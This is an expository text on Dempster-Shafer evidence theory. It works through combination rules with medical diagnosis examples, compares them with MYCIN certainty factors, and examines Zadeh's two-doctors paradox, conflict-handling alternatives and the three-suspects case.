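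Evidence against a disease is evidence for the set of all the others, so it needs no negative numbers. If a second finding counts against hepatitis with strength 0.7, we assign 0.7 to {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} and the remaining 0.3 to the frame.

### Intersecting sets and multiplying masses

To combine two sources, the conjunctive rule takes each focal set of the first with each focal set of the second. It intersects the two sets and gives the intersection the product of their masses. When several pairs have the same intersection, their products add up:

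m₁₂(A) = the sum of m₁(B) · m₂(C) over all B and C with B ∩ C = A.

Barnett (1981), in *Computational Methods for A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, draws this as a square with sides of length 1. The masses of one source divide the horizontal side and those of the other divide the vertical side. Each rectangle's area is the mass that goes to the corresponding intersection. For the first two findings, the square has four rectangles:

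| | {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} 0.7 | Frame 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **{hepatitis, cirrhosis} 0.6** | {cirrhosis} 0.42 | {hepatitis, cirrhosis} 0.18 |
| **Frame 0.4** | {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} 0.28 | Frame 0.12 |

Neither finding singles out cirrhosis, but together they give it a belief of 0.42. The belief in a liver disease is still 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.6, and the belief that the patient does not have hepatitis is still 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.7.

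Shafer's story about Betty and the fallen tree explains why we multiply the masses. Suppose the first finding is trustworthy with probability 0.6 and the second, independently, with probability 0.7. Both are then trustworthy with probability 0.42. If both are trustworthy, the patient has a liver disease other than hepatitis, which leaves only cirrhosis.

Conditioning is a special case of this procedure. The attacker who sees that post 2 is empty has a second source with mass 1 on {1, 3}, and intersecting each focal set with {1, 3} gives the result of the previous section. A vacuous source, which puts mass 1 on the whole frame, changes nothing, because intersecting a set with the frame leaves it unchanged.

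### A finding that conflicts

A third finding now supports hepatitis with strength 0.8. The doctor combines it with the four masses from the first table:

| | {cirrhosis} 0.42 | {hepatitis, cirrhosis} 0.18 | {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} 0.28 | Frame 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **{hepatitis} 0.8** | ∅ 0.336 | {hepatitis} 0.144 | ∅ 0.224 | {hepatitis} 0.096 |
| **Frame 0.2** | {cirrhosis} 0.084 | {hepatitis, cirrhosis} 0.036 | {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} 0.056 | Frame 0.024 |

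Two of the intersections are empty. Their total, K = 0.336 + 0.224 = 0.56, is the conflict mass. Dempster's rule deletes it and divides the other masses by what remains:

m(A) = m₁₂(A) / (1 − K) for every non-empty A, where K = m₁₂(∅).

The divisor here is 0.44. Hepatitis gets (0.144 + 0.096)/0.44, or about 0.545. Cirrhosis gets 0.191, {hepatitis, cirrhosis} gets 0.082, {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} gets 0.127 and the frame gets 0.055. The third finding changes the beliefs and plausibilities as follows:

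| Proposition | Belief and plausibility after two findings | After three findings |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0 to 0.30 | 0.545 to 0.682 |
| Cirrhosis | 0.42 to 1 | 0.191 to 0.455 |
| Gallstones | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.182 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.182 |
| A liver disease | 0.60 to 1 | 0.818 to 1 |

The doctor is now less sure of cirrhosis and more sure that the disease is in the liver, since hepatitis is also a liver disease. If treatment has to start at once, the doctor would use the pignistic probabilities to decide, which are 0.60 for hepatitis, 0.29 for cirrhosis and about 0.06 for each of the others. Combining the findings in a different order, or rescaling after each step instead of once at the end, would not change any of these numbers.

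The conflict mass of 0.56 is 0.7 × 0.8, the probability that the second and third findings are both trustworthy. They can't both be trustworthy, since one counts against hepatitis and the other supports it. Rescaling rules out this combination and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. The probability that the third finding is trustworthy drops from 0.8 to 0.545, and that of the second drops from 0.7 to 0.318. The probability for the first finding stays at 0.6 because it is compatible with either of them.

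This reasoning assumes a closed world, in which a contradiction can only mean that some finding is wrong. It also assigns all the belief to the remaining combinations, however improbable they were initially. This is why the best-known objection to Dempster's rule concerns cases where K is close to 1.

Gordon and Shortliffe quote Shafer's 1976 remark that he had "no conclusive a priori argument" for pooling evidence with this rule. Later work has supplied several formal arguments for it, and Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) prove in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again* that it reduces to Bayes' rule when precise probabilities are available.

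### Comparison with certainty factors

When two MYCIN rules support the same conclusion, the old and new methods give the same result. If one rule supports the bacterium *Pseudomonas* with strength 0.4 and another with strength 0.7, both methods give a combined strength of 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82. Barnett traces this formula to Jacob Bernoulli's work of about 1713.

MYCIN and Dempster's rule give different results when the evidence conflicts. With strength 0.4 for *Pseudomonas* and 0.8 against it, MYCIN computes (0.4 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.4), a certainty factor of −0.667. The weaker evidence reduces the stronger but has no separate value in the result. Dempster's rule reduces both, leaving 0.118 for *Pseudomonas*, 0.706 against it and 0.176 uncommitted.

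If both strengths are 0.8, MYCIN returns 0, the same as if nobody had run any tests. Dempster's rule gives 0.444 to each side and leaves 0.111 uncommitted. Gordon and Shortliffe prefer this result because it distinguishes balanced evidence from no evidence. It is hard to disagree, since a doctor with two strong, contradictory tests should suspect that one of them went wrong.

Dempster's rule also lets evidence for one hypothesis change the belief in another. In MYCIN, evidence for *Pseudomonas* did not change the certainty factor for *Streptococcus*, even though the two were competing answers to the same question. Under Dempster's rule, if the evidence against *Streptococcus* has strength 0.7, adding the 0.4 for *Pseudomonas* raises the belief that the organism is not *Streptococcus* to 0.82. But evidence against *Streptococcus* does not raise the belief in *Pseudomonas*, because the organism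 could be something else.

### Evidence that enters twice

Multiplying masses is legitimate only if the sources are distinct, meaning that no piece of evidence has gone into more than one of them. Dempster counted separate random samples from a population as distinct, but not the opinions of people with overlapping experience. But he based the requirement on statistical independence, and Cattaneo (2003) points out in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* that Dempster stressed how vague the meaning of independence is outside statistics.

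Dempster's rule cannot detect a repeated finding. If someone enters the 0.6 for a liver disease twice, the support becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and a third entry makes it 0.936. Suppose two colleagues both report the third finding, the 0.8 for hepatitis, after reading the same laboratory result. The second report adds no information about the patient, but it raises the combined support for hepatitis to 0.96. After combination with the other two findings, the belief in hepatitis is 0.288/0.328, or 0.878, instead of 0.545.

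Even separate tests can be dependent, for example if the same faulty machine produced both results. Suppose two tests each support a liver disease with strength 0.6, so each has a 0.4 chance of being untrustworthy. If they always fail together, the second test adds nothing and the support remains 0.6. If they never fail together, at least one is always trustworthy and the support is 1. The figure of 0.84 is correct only if the failures are independent, and doctors seldom have data to show that they are.

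*Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies of Evidence* (Denœux, 2007) proposes a cautious rule for sources that may overlap. Each finding is described by the set it supports and a weight w, the share of mass left on the frame. The three findings about the patient have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Any mass function that leaves some mass on the frame breaks down uniquely into weighted sets of this kind, with a weight of 1 for sets that receive no direct support. For each set, the conjunctive rule multiplies the two sources' weights, while the cautious rule takes the smaller one, so combining a mass function with itself under the cautious rule changes nothing.

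Suppose one specialist has combined the scan with the finding against hepatitis, and another has combined the same scan with the finding for hepatitis. Their weights are:

| Set | First specialist | Second specialist | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {hepatitis, cirrhosis} | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {hepatitis} | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

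Multiplying counts the scan twice and, after rescaling, gives a belief of 0.927 in a liver disease. Taking the minimum recovers the three original weights, which give the correct belief of 0.818. The doctor can do this without knowing which evidence the specialists shared.

However, the cautious rule also discards real corroboration. Two fully independent tests that each support a liver disease with strength 0.6 still give only 0.6 when combined. The rule can also produce a more committed result than the conjunctive rule when a mass function has weights above 1, which Smets interpreted as reasons not to believe something. Combining such a mass function with a vacuous source can even change it. Denœux answers that most belief functions in practice, including those that come from experts, do not have weights above 1. In another of his examples, the cautious rule assigns 0.61 to the empty set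 while the conjunctive rule assigns 0.27, so the cautious rule does not necessarily reduce conflict.

Cattaneo had earlier chosen the opposite priority, with a rule that keeps conflict as low as possible. The rule also counts repeated evidence only once, but its result can depend on how one groups three or more sources.

If a vacuous source must change nothing, fewer combination rules are suitable. Pichon and Denœux (2010) prove in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* that the conjunctive rule is the least committed of the rules that work on weights and meet this requirement. This is a good argument for using it when the sources are distinct, but it does not help a doctor who suspects that they overlap.

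### The cost of computing

With four diseases, a doctor can do the calculation by hand. For n hypotheses, a program that intersects every subset from one source with every subset from the other computes 2^n × 2^n = 2^(2n) products. That is 256 for four diseases, about a million for ten and about a trillion for twenty. *Complexity of hierarchical trees in evidence theory* (1994) describes a data structure that lowers the worst-case bound to 2^(2n−2), a quarter as many, but this helps little because the bound still quadruples with each added hypothesis.

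If a patient can have several diseases at once, the hypotheses no longer exclude each other. One could make every combination of diseases a separate hypothesis, but Gordon and Shortliffe calculate that for INTERNIST, another medical program of the time, which covered about 600 diseases, the frame would have 2^600 members and 2^(2^600) subsets. They recommend dividing the diseases into groups of competing diagnoses, each with its own frame, much as INTERNIST already did. MYCIN avoided the problem by treating each infecting organism as a separate question.

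Most sources have only a few focal sets, so a program can skip the subsets with no mass. But each new finding can double the number of focal sets, as it did for the jaundice patient, from two to four. Barnett concluded that a direct implementation takes exponential time, but added in a footnote, "I have not proved this". Orponen (1990) showed in *Dempster's rule of combination is #P-complete* that the problem is as hard as any in #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist, such as how many ways there are to make a logical formula true. A fast general method for Dempster's rule would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class.

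Computing the conflict mass K exactly requires counting combinations of findings. Suppose there are k findings, each with mass 1/2 on some set and 1/2 on the frame. Each finding is either trustworthy or not, which makes 2^k equally likely combinations, and K is the fraction in which the trustworthy findings contradict each other. Random sampling can estimate both K and the beliefs. A program decides at random which findings to trust, intersects their sets, discards the draw if the sets have no element in common, and repeats. For the jaundice patient it would discard 56% of the draws, and it would discard more as K approaches 1.

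Barnett shows that the time needed for exact calculation grows only in proportion to the number of hypotheses if every finding is for or against a single one. The program pools the support for each hypothesis and the evidence against it, combines the two, and then merges the results across hypotheses with a formula that avoids listing any subsets. MYCIN's rules had this form. Gordon and Shortliffe apply the method to eight rules about three bacteria. Two of the rules support *Streptococcus*, with a combined strength of 0.58. Its final belief is higher, at 0.704, because the evidence against the other two bacteria also counts in its favor. Its plausibility is 0.816.

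But the scan in the jaundice case supports a pair of diseases, and Barnett's condition excludes such evidence. The shortcut therefore gives up the ability to use evidence about groups of diseases, which made the theory attractive for medicine. Barnett suggests dividing the possibilities in several ways and treating each division as a separate frame. In his example, a host choosing music for a dinner guest considers the style, then whether the guest likes singing, then the instruments. For the jaundice patient, "inside or outside the liver" could be a frame with two answers, and the scan would support one of them. The program would still have to combine the results from the different frames.

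Gordon and Shortliffe had not yet put the theory into MYCIN when they wrote, and they expected the amount of computation to grow exponentially if they reorganized MYCIN's knowledge into groups and subgroups. *Implementing Dempster's rule for hierarchical evidence* (Shafer and Logan, 1987) gives an efficient method for cases where each finding is for or against one group and the groups form a tree, so that any two are either nested or have no members in common. The jaundice findings meet both conditions, because hepatitis and cirrhosis branch off from "liver disease", gallstones and cancer branch off from "outside the liver", and the finding against hepatitis is evidence against a single branch. The calculation works through the tree a few neighboring groups at a time.

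A finding that supported {cirrhosis, cancer} would break this structure, because that set takes one disease from each side of the tree. *Using hierarchies to efficiently combine evidence with Dempster's rule of combination* (Pinto Prieto and de Haan, 2022) shows that a program can quickly check whether a collection of evidence fits some tree. For collections that fit no tree, the paper gives an algorithm whose running time grows steeply with a particular feature of the evidence but not with its overall size.

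## Two doctors who disagree: Zadeh's objection and the replies

For the jaundice patient, the conflict mass was 0.56, so Dempster's rule deleted a little over half of the belief. The best-known objection to the rule concerns a patient for whom it deletes nearly all of it. Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors who examine the same person and consider three diagnoses: meningitis, concussion and a brain tumor. The first doctor gives meningitis 0.99 and a tumor 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and a tumor 0.01. The conjunctive rule produces four products:

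| | {concussion} 0.99 | {tumor} 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **{meningitis} 0.99** | ∅ 0.9801 | ∅ 0.0099 |
| **{tumor} 0.01** | ∅ 0.0099 | {tumor} 0.0001 |

Three of the four intersections are empty, so K = 0.9801 + 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. Dempster's rule then divides the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001. The tumor therefore gets belief 1, and meningitis and concussion get plausibility 0, although both doctors thought a tumor very unlikely.

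The result hardly depends on the exact figures. Dezert, Tchamova and Han use 0.9 and 0.1 in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example* and get the same certainty. Even if each doctor had given the tumor one chance in a million, the combined belief in it would still be 1.

### Zadeh's case against rescaling

Zadeh first raised the objection in a 1979 Berkeley memorandum on the validity of Dempster's rule. Dezert (2002), in *Foundations for a New Theory of Plausible and Paradoxical Reasoning*, says that Zadeh gave Smets the example at a dinner in Acapulco in 1982, three years after the memorandum.

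Zadeh returned to the subject in a 1984 review of Shafer's book for the magazine of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. In it, he imagines a defense minister who asks a group of experts where a foreign submarine is hiding. Some name a region, and others answer that there is no submarine. Rescaling amounts to discarding the second group's answers. If two of ten experts place the submarine in a certain bay and the other eight deny that it exists, rescaling raises the support for that bay from 0.2 to 1.

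Zadeh (1986) recast the theory in terms of database tables in a third text, *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) derive a test from this idea in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, an abstract from about 1986 that reappeared online in 2013. Each row of the table is an individual, and each source fills one column with the set of values it allows for that individual. Two sources can be combined only if some table with the right proportions has overlapping entries in every row. The two doctors fail this test because "meningitis" would fill 99% of the first doctor's column and overlaps with nothing that the second doctor allows.

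This test forbids too many other combinations. In a table, the jaundice findings for and against hepatitis (strengths 0.8 and 0.7) would have to share at least half of the rows and would contradict each other there, so the doctor could not combine them. The test makes sense for records about many individuals, where a contradiction is an error in the table. In the jaundice case, the contradiction was useful because it lowered the doctor's trust in both findings. An early reply, *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013), builds a different relational model, with masses as conditional distributions, in which Zadeh's test does not restrict Dempster's rule.

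Rescaling may also be the wrong thing to blame. *Evidence as Opinions of Experts* (2013) argues that one can drop the rescaling step from Dempster's rule because it is "essentially irrelevant" to how evidence combines. Rescaling multiplies every remaining mass by the same factor, so it can't change how the hypotheses compare. Without it, the doctors' patient has 0.0001 for a tumor and exactly 0 for meningitis and for concussion, so both of the likely diagnoses are ruled out before any rescaling.

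### Taking the doctors at their word

Meningitis and concussion disappear because each doctor rules one of them out. The first doctor puts no mass on any set that contains concussion, so concussion has plausibility 0, which is much stronger than calling it unlikely. The second doctor excludes meningitis in the same way. If both exclusions are correct and the list of diagnoses is complete, the patient has a tumor, however surprising that is. Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, calls this the natural result when both doctors are reliable and independent.

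Ordinary probability theory gives the same answer. Each doctor assigns mass only to single diseases, so the masses form a probability distribution. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives conditions under which it is correct to multiply two such reports. Both reports must be well calibrated, they must start from the same prior probability, and the observations behind them must be independent given the true disease. One then divides the product by the prior, so that the prior counts only once. The product is 0.99 × 0 for meningitis, 0 × 0.99 for concussion, and 0.01 × 0.01 for the tumor. After rescaling, the tumor has probability 1 under any prior that leaves it possible. Anyone who accepts the doctors' numbers and these three conditions must therefore conclude that the patient has the tumor, with or without belief functions.

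But the result is very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Suppose each doctor moves 0.001 from their own favored diagnosis to the other doctor's. The products are now 0.989 × 0.001 = 0.000989 for meningitis, the same for concussion, and 0.0001 for the tumor. After rescaling, meningitis and concussion have 0.476 each, and the tumor has fallen from certainty to 0.048. Xu and colleagues, who defend Dempster's rule, recommend perturbing the inputs like this to handle such cases.

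A real doctor probably would not mean those zeros. Someone who says "99% meningitis, maybe 1% a tumor" has probably rounded, or has not thought about concussion. Daniel also considers the possibility that the doctors are fully competent, but the person who turned their opinions into masses misunderstood them. In his corrected version, the doctor who favors concussion gives it 0.89, with 0.01 for a tumor and 0.10 for the whole frame. The other gives 0.80 to meningitis, 0.01 to a tumor, 0.05 to the pair of them and 0.14 to the frame. Dempster's rule then yields 0.550 for concussion, 0.353 for meningitis and 0.013 for a tumor, with 0.022 on the pair and 0.062 on the frame. This result looks reasonable, even though K is still as high as 0.77.

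The rule gives the right answer for the doctors as Zadeh described them, so the defense succeeds, but people will often supply masses like theirs without meaning them literally. The final masses don't reveal this problem, since "tumor: 1" looks the same whether two sources agreed completely or almost not at all. A careful user could also check K, the degree of conflict, and Dezert urges extreme caution about it before anyone acts on the result. A value of 0.9999 should certainly alarm people, but lower values are harder to interpret. If two doctors each split their belief evenly between meningitis and a tumor, they agree perfectly, yet K is 0.5. Dezert repeats an example from the engineer Samuel Blackman in which an observation conflicts more with a prediction that matches it exactly than with one that is mostly uncommitted.

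### Discounting

If the zeros are suspect, one remedy is to stop treating the doctors as infallible. Discounting does this before the combination. A source with reliability r, between 0 and 1, keeps the fraction r of each of its masses, and the remaining 1 − r goes to the whole frame:

m′(A) = r · m(A) for every A other than Ω,

m′(Ω) = r · m(Ω) + (1 − r).

At r = 1 nothing changes, and at r = 0 the mass function becomes vacuous. With a reliability of 0.9, the first doctor has 0.891 on meningitis, 0.009 on a tumor and 0.1 on the frame. The second has the same masses with concussion in place of meningitis. The products are now:

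| | {concussion} 0.891 | {tumor} 0.009 | Frame 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **{meningitis} 0.891** | ∅ 0.793881 | ∅ 0.008019 | {meningitis} 0.0891 |
| **{tumor} 0.009** | ∅ 0.008019 | {tumor} 0.000081 | {tumor} 0.0009 |
| **Frame 0.1** | {concussion} 0.0891 | {tumor} 0.0009 | Frame 0.01 |

K falls to about 0.81. After rescaling, meningitis and concussion each have mass 0.469, the tumor has 0.010 and the frame has 0.053. The tumor's mass is again about what each doctor gave it, and its plausibility is only 0.063.

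One might worry that this depends on a convenient choice of r. It doesn't, over a very wide range:

| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis and concussion, each | Tumor | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 0.471 | 0.057 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The tumor becomes the leading diagnosis only if each doctor is unreliable less than about once in 9,700 cases. Few doctors are that reliable, and I think this is the best answer to Zadeh. His example combines two opinions that contradict each other 99.99% of the time while assuming that neither doctor can ever be wrong.

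Skau and colleagues consider the problem "diminished, though not fully resolved" by discounting. Meningitis and concussion are still tied here, which is what the evidence supports when nobody knows which doctor is more reliable. If someone does know, the doctors can be given different reliabilities. With 0.9 for the first doctor and 0.6 for the second, meningitis gets 0.775 and concussion 0.129.

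Determining the reliabilities is harder. A hospital could in principle check a doctor's past diagnoses, but most users of belief functions have to guess, and the guess matters much more when it differs between sources than when it is the same for all of them. More fundamentally, Xu and colleagues argue that Shafer's discounting breaks the link with probability because it assigns the leftover belief to the whole frame, where it can't be distinguished from belief that the source itself left uncommitted. Their "evidential reasoning rule" keeps the leftover part separate, so that other evidence can redistribute it. When every source is fully reliable and has full weight, this rule reduces to Dempster's.

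### Diseases that can occur together

The calculation assumes that the patient has exactly one of the three conditions. Skau and colleagues raise this point with a weather version of the example, in which two meteorologists choose among rain, snow and hail. It can rain and snow at once, so these hypotheses are not mutually exclusive.

Their weather version contains a slip. They describe Alice as expecting rain with a slight chance of hail, but the masses they print for her are 0.9 on {rain} and 0.1 on {rain, snow}. Bob has 0.9 on {snow} and 0.1 on {snow, hail}. They report that Dempster's rule makes hail certain, but with the printed masses the only two non-empty intersections are both {snow}, with products of 0.09 and 0.01, so the rule makes snow certain and K is 0.9. That result isn't paradoxical, since Bob expected snow and Alice had not ruled it out. If Alice's 0.1 goes to {rain, hail},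 as the description suggests, K is 0.99 and hail does become certain.

Skau and colleagues repair the frame by making each combination of the three conditions a separate hypothesis, eight in all. "Meningitis" now stands for a set of four hypotheses: meningitis alone, with concussion, with a tumor, or with both. The other two diagnoses also stand for sets of four. Any two of these sets overlap, so K = 0. The combined masses are 0.9801 on "meningitis and concussion", 0.0099 on "meningitis and a tumor", 0.0099 on "concussion and a tumor" and 0.0001 on "a tumor". Any condition not named remains possible. The resulting belief is 0.99 for meningitis, 0.99 for concussion and 0.0199 for a tumor.

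This is a sensible answer if each doctor detected one condition and said nothing about the others. But the longer list alone does not produce it; someone also has to ask the doctors what they meant. If the first doctor meant "meningitis and nothing else", the 0.99 belongs on a single hypothesis, the second doctor's 0.99 belongs on a different one, and the conflict returns in full. The reply also applies only to questions where several answers can be true together.

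### Sending the conflict somewhere else

Many researchers have preferred to keep the doctors' numbers and change the combination rule. The best-known alternatives start from the same table of products but differ in where they assign the 0.9999 of conflicting mass. Smets leaves it on the empty set, an option relevant to the case of the three murder suspects.

Ronald Yager's 1987 rule assigns the conflicting mass to the whole frame, on the view that contradictory sources provide no information. The tumor keeps its 0.0001 and the frame gets 0.9999. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed a more discriminating rule in 1988. When two focal sets conflict, the product of their masses goes to their union, on the assumption that at least one source is right. The 0.9801 goes to {meningitis, concussion}, and 0.0099 goes to each of the pairs that contain the tumor. The plausibility of a tumor is then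 only 0.0199, compared with 0.99 for each of the other two diagnoses. Yager's rule gives all three a plausibility of practically 1, so it loses the doctors' agreement that a tumor is unlikely.

Proportional conflict redistribution returns each product to the sets that clashed, in proportion to the masses they brought. The 0.9801 splits evenly between meningitis and concussion. Of the 0.0099 from the clash between meningitis and a tumor, 99% goes back to meningitis and 1% to the tumor, and the clash between concussion and a tumor works in the same way. The table compares the results, with a plain average of the two opinions in the last row:

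| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumor | Larger sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Dempster, reliability 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | frame 0.053 |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | frame 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | {meningitis, concussion} 0.9801, each pair with a tumor 0.0099 |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | none |
| Average | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | none |

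Daniel lists two more rules. His own minC rule gives 0.3267 each to meningitis, to concussion and to "meningitis or concussion", and 0.0199 to a tumor. Koichi Yamada's rule, based on compromise, gives nearly the same figures as proportional redistribution. Daniel objects that these figures are counterintuitive too. The tumor is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, yet combining their opinions lowers its mass from 0.01 to 0.0003.

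What all the replacement rules in the table give up is the independence of order that Dempster's rule showed with the jaundice findings. To see what this is worth, add a third doctor who agrees exactly with the first. Two doctors now favor meningitis and one favors concussion. We can combine the two who disagree first and bring in the third afterwards, or start with the two who agree. The belief in meningitis comes out as follows:

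| Rule | Disagreeing pair first | Agreeing pair first |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 |
| Dempster, reliability 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Yager | 0.990 | 0 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.980 | 0 |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.829 | 0.507 |

Under Yager's rule, combining the first two doctors' opinions gives near-total ignorance, so the opinion added last decides the outcome. If the doctor who favors concussion is added last, the conflict moves almost all the mass to the frame, and the agreement between the other two is lost. Dubois and Prade's rule behaves in much the same way. Averaging pairs in sequence also makes the result depend on the order, because the last opinion gets half the weight.

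Redistributing the conflict only once, after every source has reported, removes the dependence on order. Under Yager's rule, the three doctors together then leave a mass of 0.999999 on the frame, so there is no belief in meningitis even though a majority favors it. This approach also requires storing every earlier report, or at least the products before redistribution, which is inconvenient for a system that receives evidence continuously. Dempster's rule without discounting also fails to reflect the majority, since it still makes the tumor certain. Discounting is the only method in the table that reflects the majority and does not depend on the order of the reports.

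The replacement rules also no longer agree with Bayes' rule. Suppose two doctors start from an even prior and, on independent evidence, each give meningitis 0.6 and a tumor 0.4. Dempster's rule multiplies and rescales these figures, which raises meningitis to 0.36/0.52, or 0.69, as independent corroboration should. Yager's rule gives meningitis a belief of 0.36, lower than either doctor's figure, and assigns the conflicting 0.48 to the whole frame. Xu and colleagues say that, as far as they know, every alternative that followed Zadeh's critique is non-probabilistic in this sense.

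In return, the new rules always produce a result. If the first doctor were completely certain of meningitis and the second completely certain of concussion, K would be 1 and Dempster's rule would divide zero by zero. Yager's rule would return the vacuous mass function, and Dubois and Prade's rule would assign all the mass to {meningitis, concussion}.

### A dispute that continues

Jean Dezert and his collaborators have argued against Dempster's rule for more than twenty years. One of their arguments uses an electrical circuit, the "Z-box", to reproduce the version of the example with 0.9 and 0.1. A 6-volt battery feeds two branches, one for each doctor, and three lamps represent the diagnoses. The first branch alone sends 32.5 milliamps through lamp A, none through lamp B and 3.6 through lamp C. The second branch alone does the same with A and B exchanged. In a software simulation with both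 branches on, the currents through A, B and C were 32.5, 32.5 and 6.9 milliamps, or shares of about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Dezert and colleagues conclude that Dempster's rule does not match the way nature combines the two sources.

This argument seems weak to me. Currents add, so a circuit like this was bound to return something close to an average. If two doctors both gave meningitis 0.9, the circuit would show 0.9 again, no matter how independent their examinations were. The shares also aren't degrees of belief. The question in the experiment is which lamp is brightest, and with only the first branch on, lamp A is certain to be the brightest, so there is no 10% chance that it is lamp C.

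Tammet and colleagues give a better account of averaging, which is correct when each report describes one of several possible cases and we don't know which case applies. If exactly one of Zadeh's doctors has the right patient's file, and each is equally likely to have it, averaging correctly gives 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. If both examined the patient and their observations are independent, multiplying is correct. Zadeh's story suggests the second situation, but most people react to it by thinking that one doctor must have made a mistake, which is closer to the first.

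A second argument from the critics involves less conflict. Suppose the first doctor puts 0.7 on meningitis and 0.3 on {meningitis, concussion}. The second puts 0.4 on {meningitis, concussion}, 0.5 on a tumor and 0.1 on the frame. Dempster's rule returns the first doctor's masses unchanged, and would do so even if the second doctor had put 0.99 on the tumor. Dezert and colleagues find it abnormal that an informative source should have no influence.

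Xu and colleagues reply that the first doctor has excluded a tumor, and that the second has no view on how to divide the rest between meningitis and concussion. If we trust the first doctor completely, the second has nothing to add. The reply is correct, and it exposes the same weakness as before. If the first doctor's reliability is 0.9, the second opinion affects the result, and meningitis drops from 0.7 to 0.573 while the tumor rises from 0 to 0.091.

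The two camps also disagree about whether Dempster's rule extends Bayes' rule. Dezert and colleagues say it does not, because the two rules give different results whenever the prior is informative. Xu and colleagues rework one of their examples, in which a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.2 and three independent observations, each taken alone, would change it to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. Combining those three probabilities directly by Dempster's rule gives 0.143, but the correct Bayesian answer is 0.727. The results differ because each of the three probabilities already includes the low prior, which is therefore counted three times. Xu and colleagues remove the prior from each probability, which leaves 0.308, 0.8 and 0.857, and then use Dempster's rule to combine these values with the prior once. This gives 0.727, the same as Bayes' rule.

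Xu and colleagues are right about the mathematics, but the critics have a practical point. A doctor's diagnosis normally reflects how common each disease is, so combining diagnoses directly with Dempster's rule counts that background knowledge once for every doctor. The error doesn't show in Zadeh's example because the zeros determine the result whatever prior is used.

Papers still appear on Zadeh's example. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calls it "a critical failure of the conflict resolution mechanism" and recommends possibility theory, which it says reports the contradiction instead of hiding it. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) tests a new rule on a case of extreme conflict and counts it a success that the two leading hypotheses get 0.4999 each. Proportional redistribution and Yamada's rule also give 0.4999 for Zadeh's patient, so the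 result confirms that the new rule gives the answer its designers expected but hardly shows that it is better than those two.

Tammet and colleagues run a more informative test of the rules by simulating situations in which they know how the reports arise. They can then calculate the correct probability and see which rule recovers it. They also find that counting right and wrong decisions can fail to reveal differences between rules. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8 on a yes-or-no question, averaging gives 0.55, while multiplying and normalizing gives 0.63. Both lead to "yes" if the threshold is one half, but if a treatment is worth its side effects only when the probability is above 0.6, only the second result justifies it.

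## Three murder suspects: when the culprit may not be on the list

With Zadeh's two doctors, Dempster's rule deleted 99.99% of the belief on the assumption that the patient had one of three diseases. Smets preferred to leave such mass on the empty set. A murder case he introduced in 1988 is a good test of that choice because the calculation is short enough to follow by eye.

In *Probabilistic Belief Change* (Voorbraak 2013, first published in 1999), a crime lord called Big Boss ordered one of three assassins, Peter, Paul or Mary, to kill Mr. Jones. Big Boss tossed a fair coin to decide between a man and a woman, but nobody knows how he would have chosen between the two men. The detective therefore puts mass 0.5 on {Peter, Paul} and 0.5 on {Mary}.

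### Peter's alibi

It then turns out that Peter was being questioned at the police station about another crime when Jones died. Conditioning on this moves the 0.5 on {Peter, Paul} to {Paul}, so Paul and Mary each have belief 0.5.

A Bayesian who splits the men's 0.5 equally starts with 0.25 for Peter, 0.25 for Paul and 0.5 for Mary. Removing Peter and rescaling gives Paul 1/3 and Mary 2/3. Smets rejects the equal split, as he did with the broken circuit, because no evidence supports it. He adds that claiming that the choice between the men has a probability already means claiming some information.

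Halpern and Fagin also refuse to split the men's probability of 1/2 equally between Peter and Paul, but they get a range of answers, as in the three prisoners puzzle. If Big Boss would pick Paul with probability α when the coin toss selects a man, Paul's probability after Peter's alibi is α/(1 + α), which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Smets's answer is 1/2, the top of that range, which corresponds to α = 1, where Big Boss would never have picked Peter.

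Voorbraak agrees with Halpern and Fagin about the alibi, but describes a different discovery that would justify Smets's answer. An undercover agent might report that Big Boss had decided to pick Paul if the coin toss selected a man. That report describes Big Boss's method, so α becomes 1 and Paul and Mary are equally likely. Peter's alibi is evidence only about what happened on the night, not about the method.

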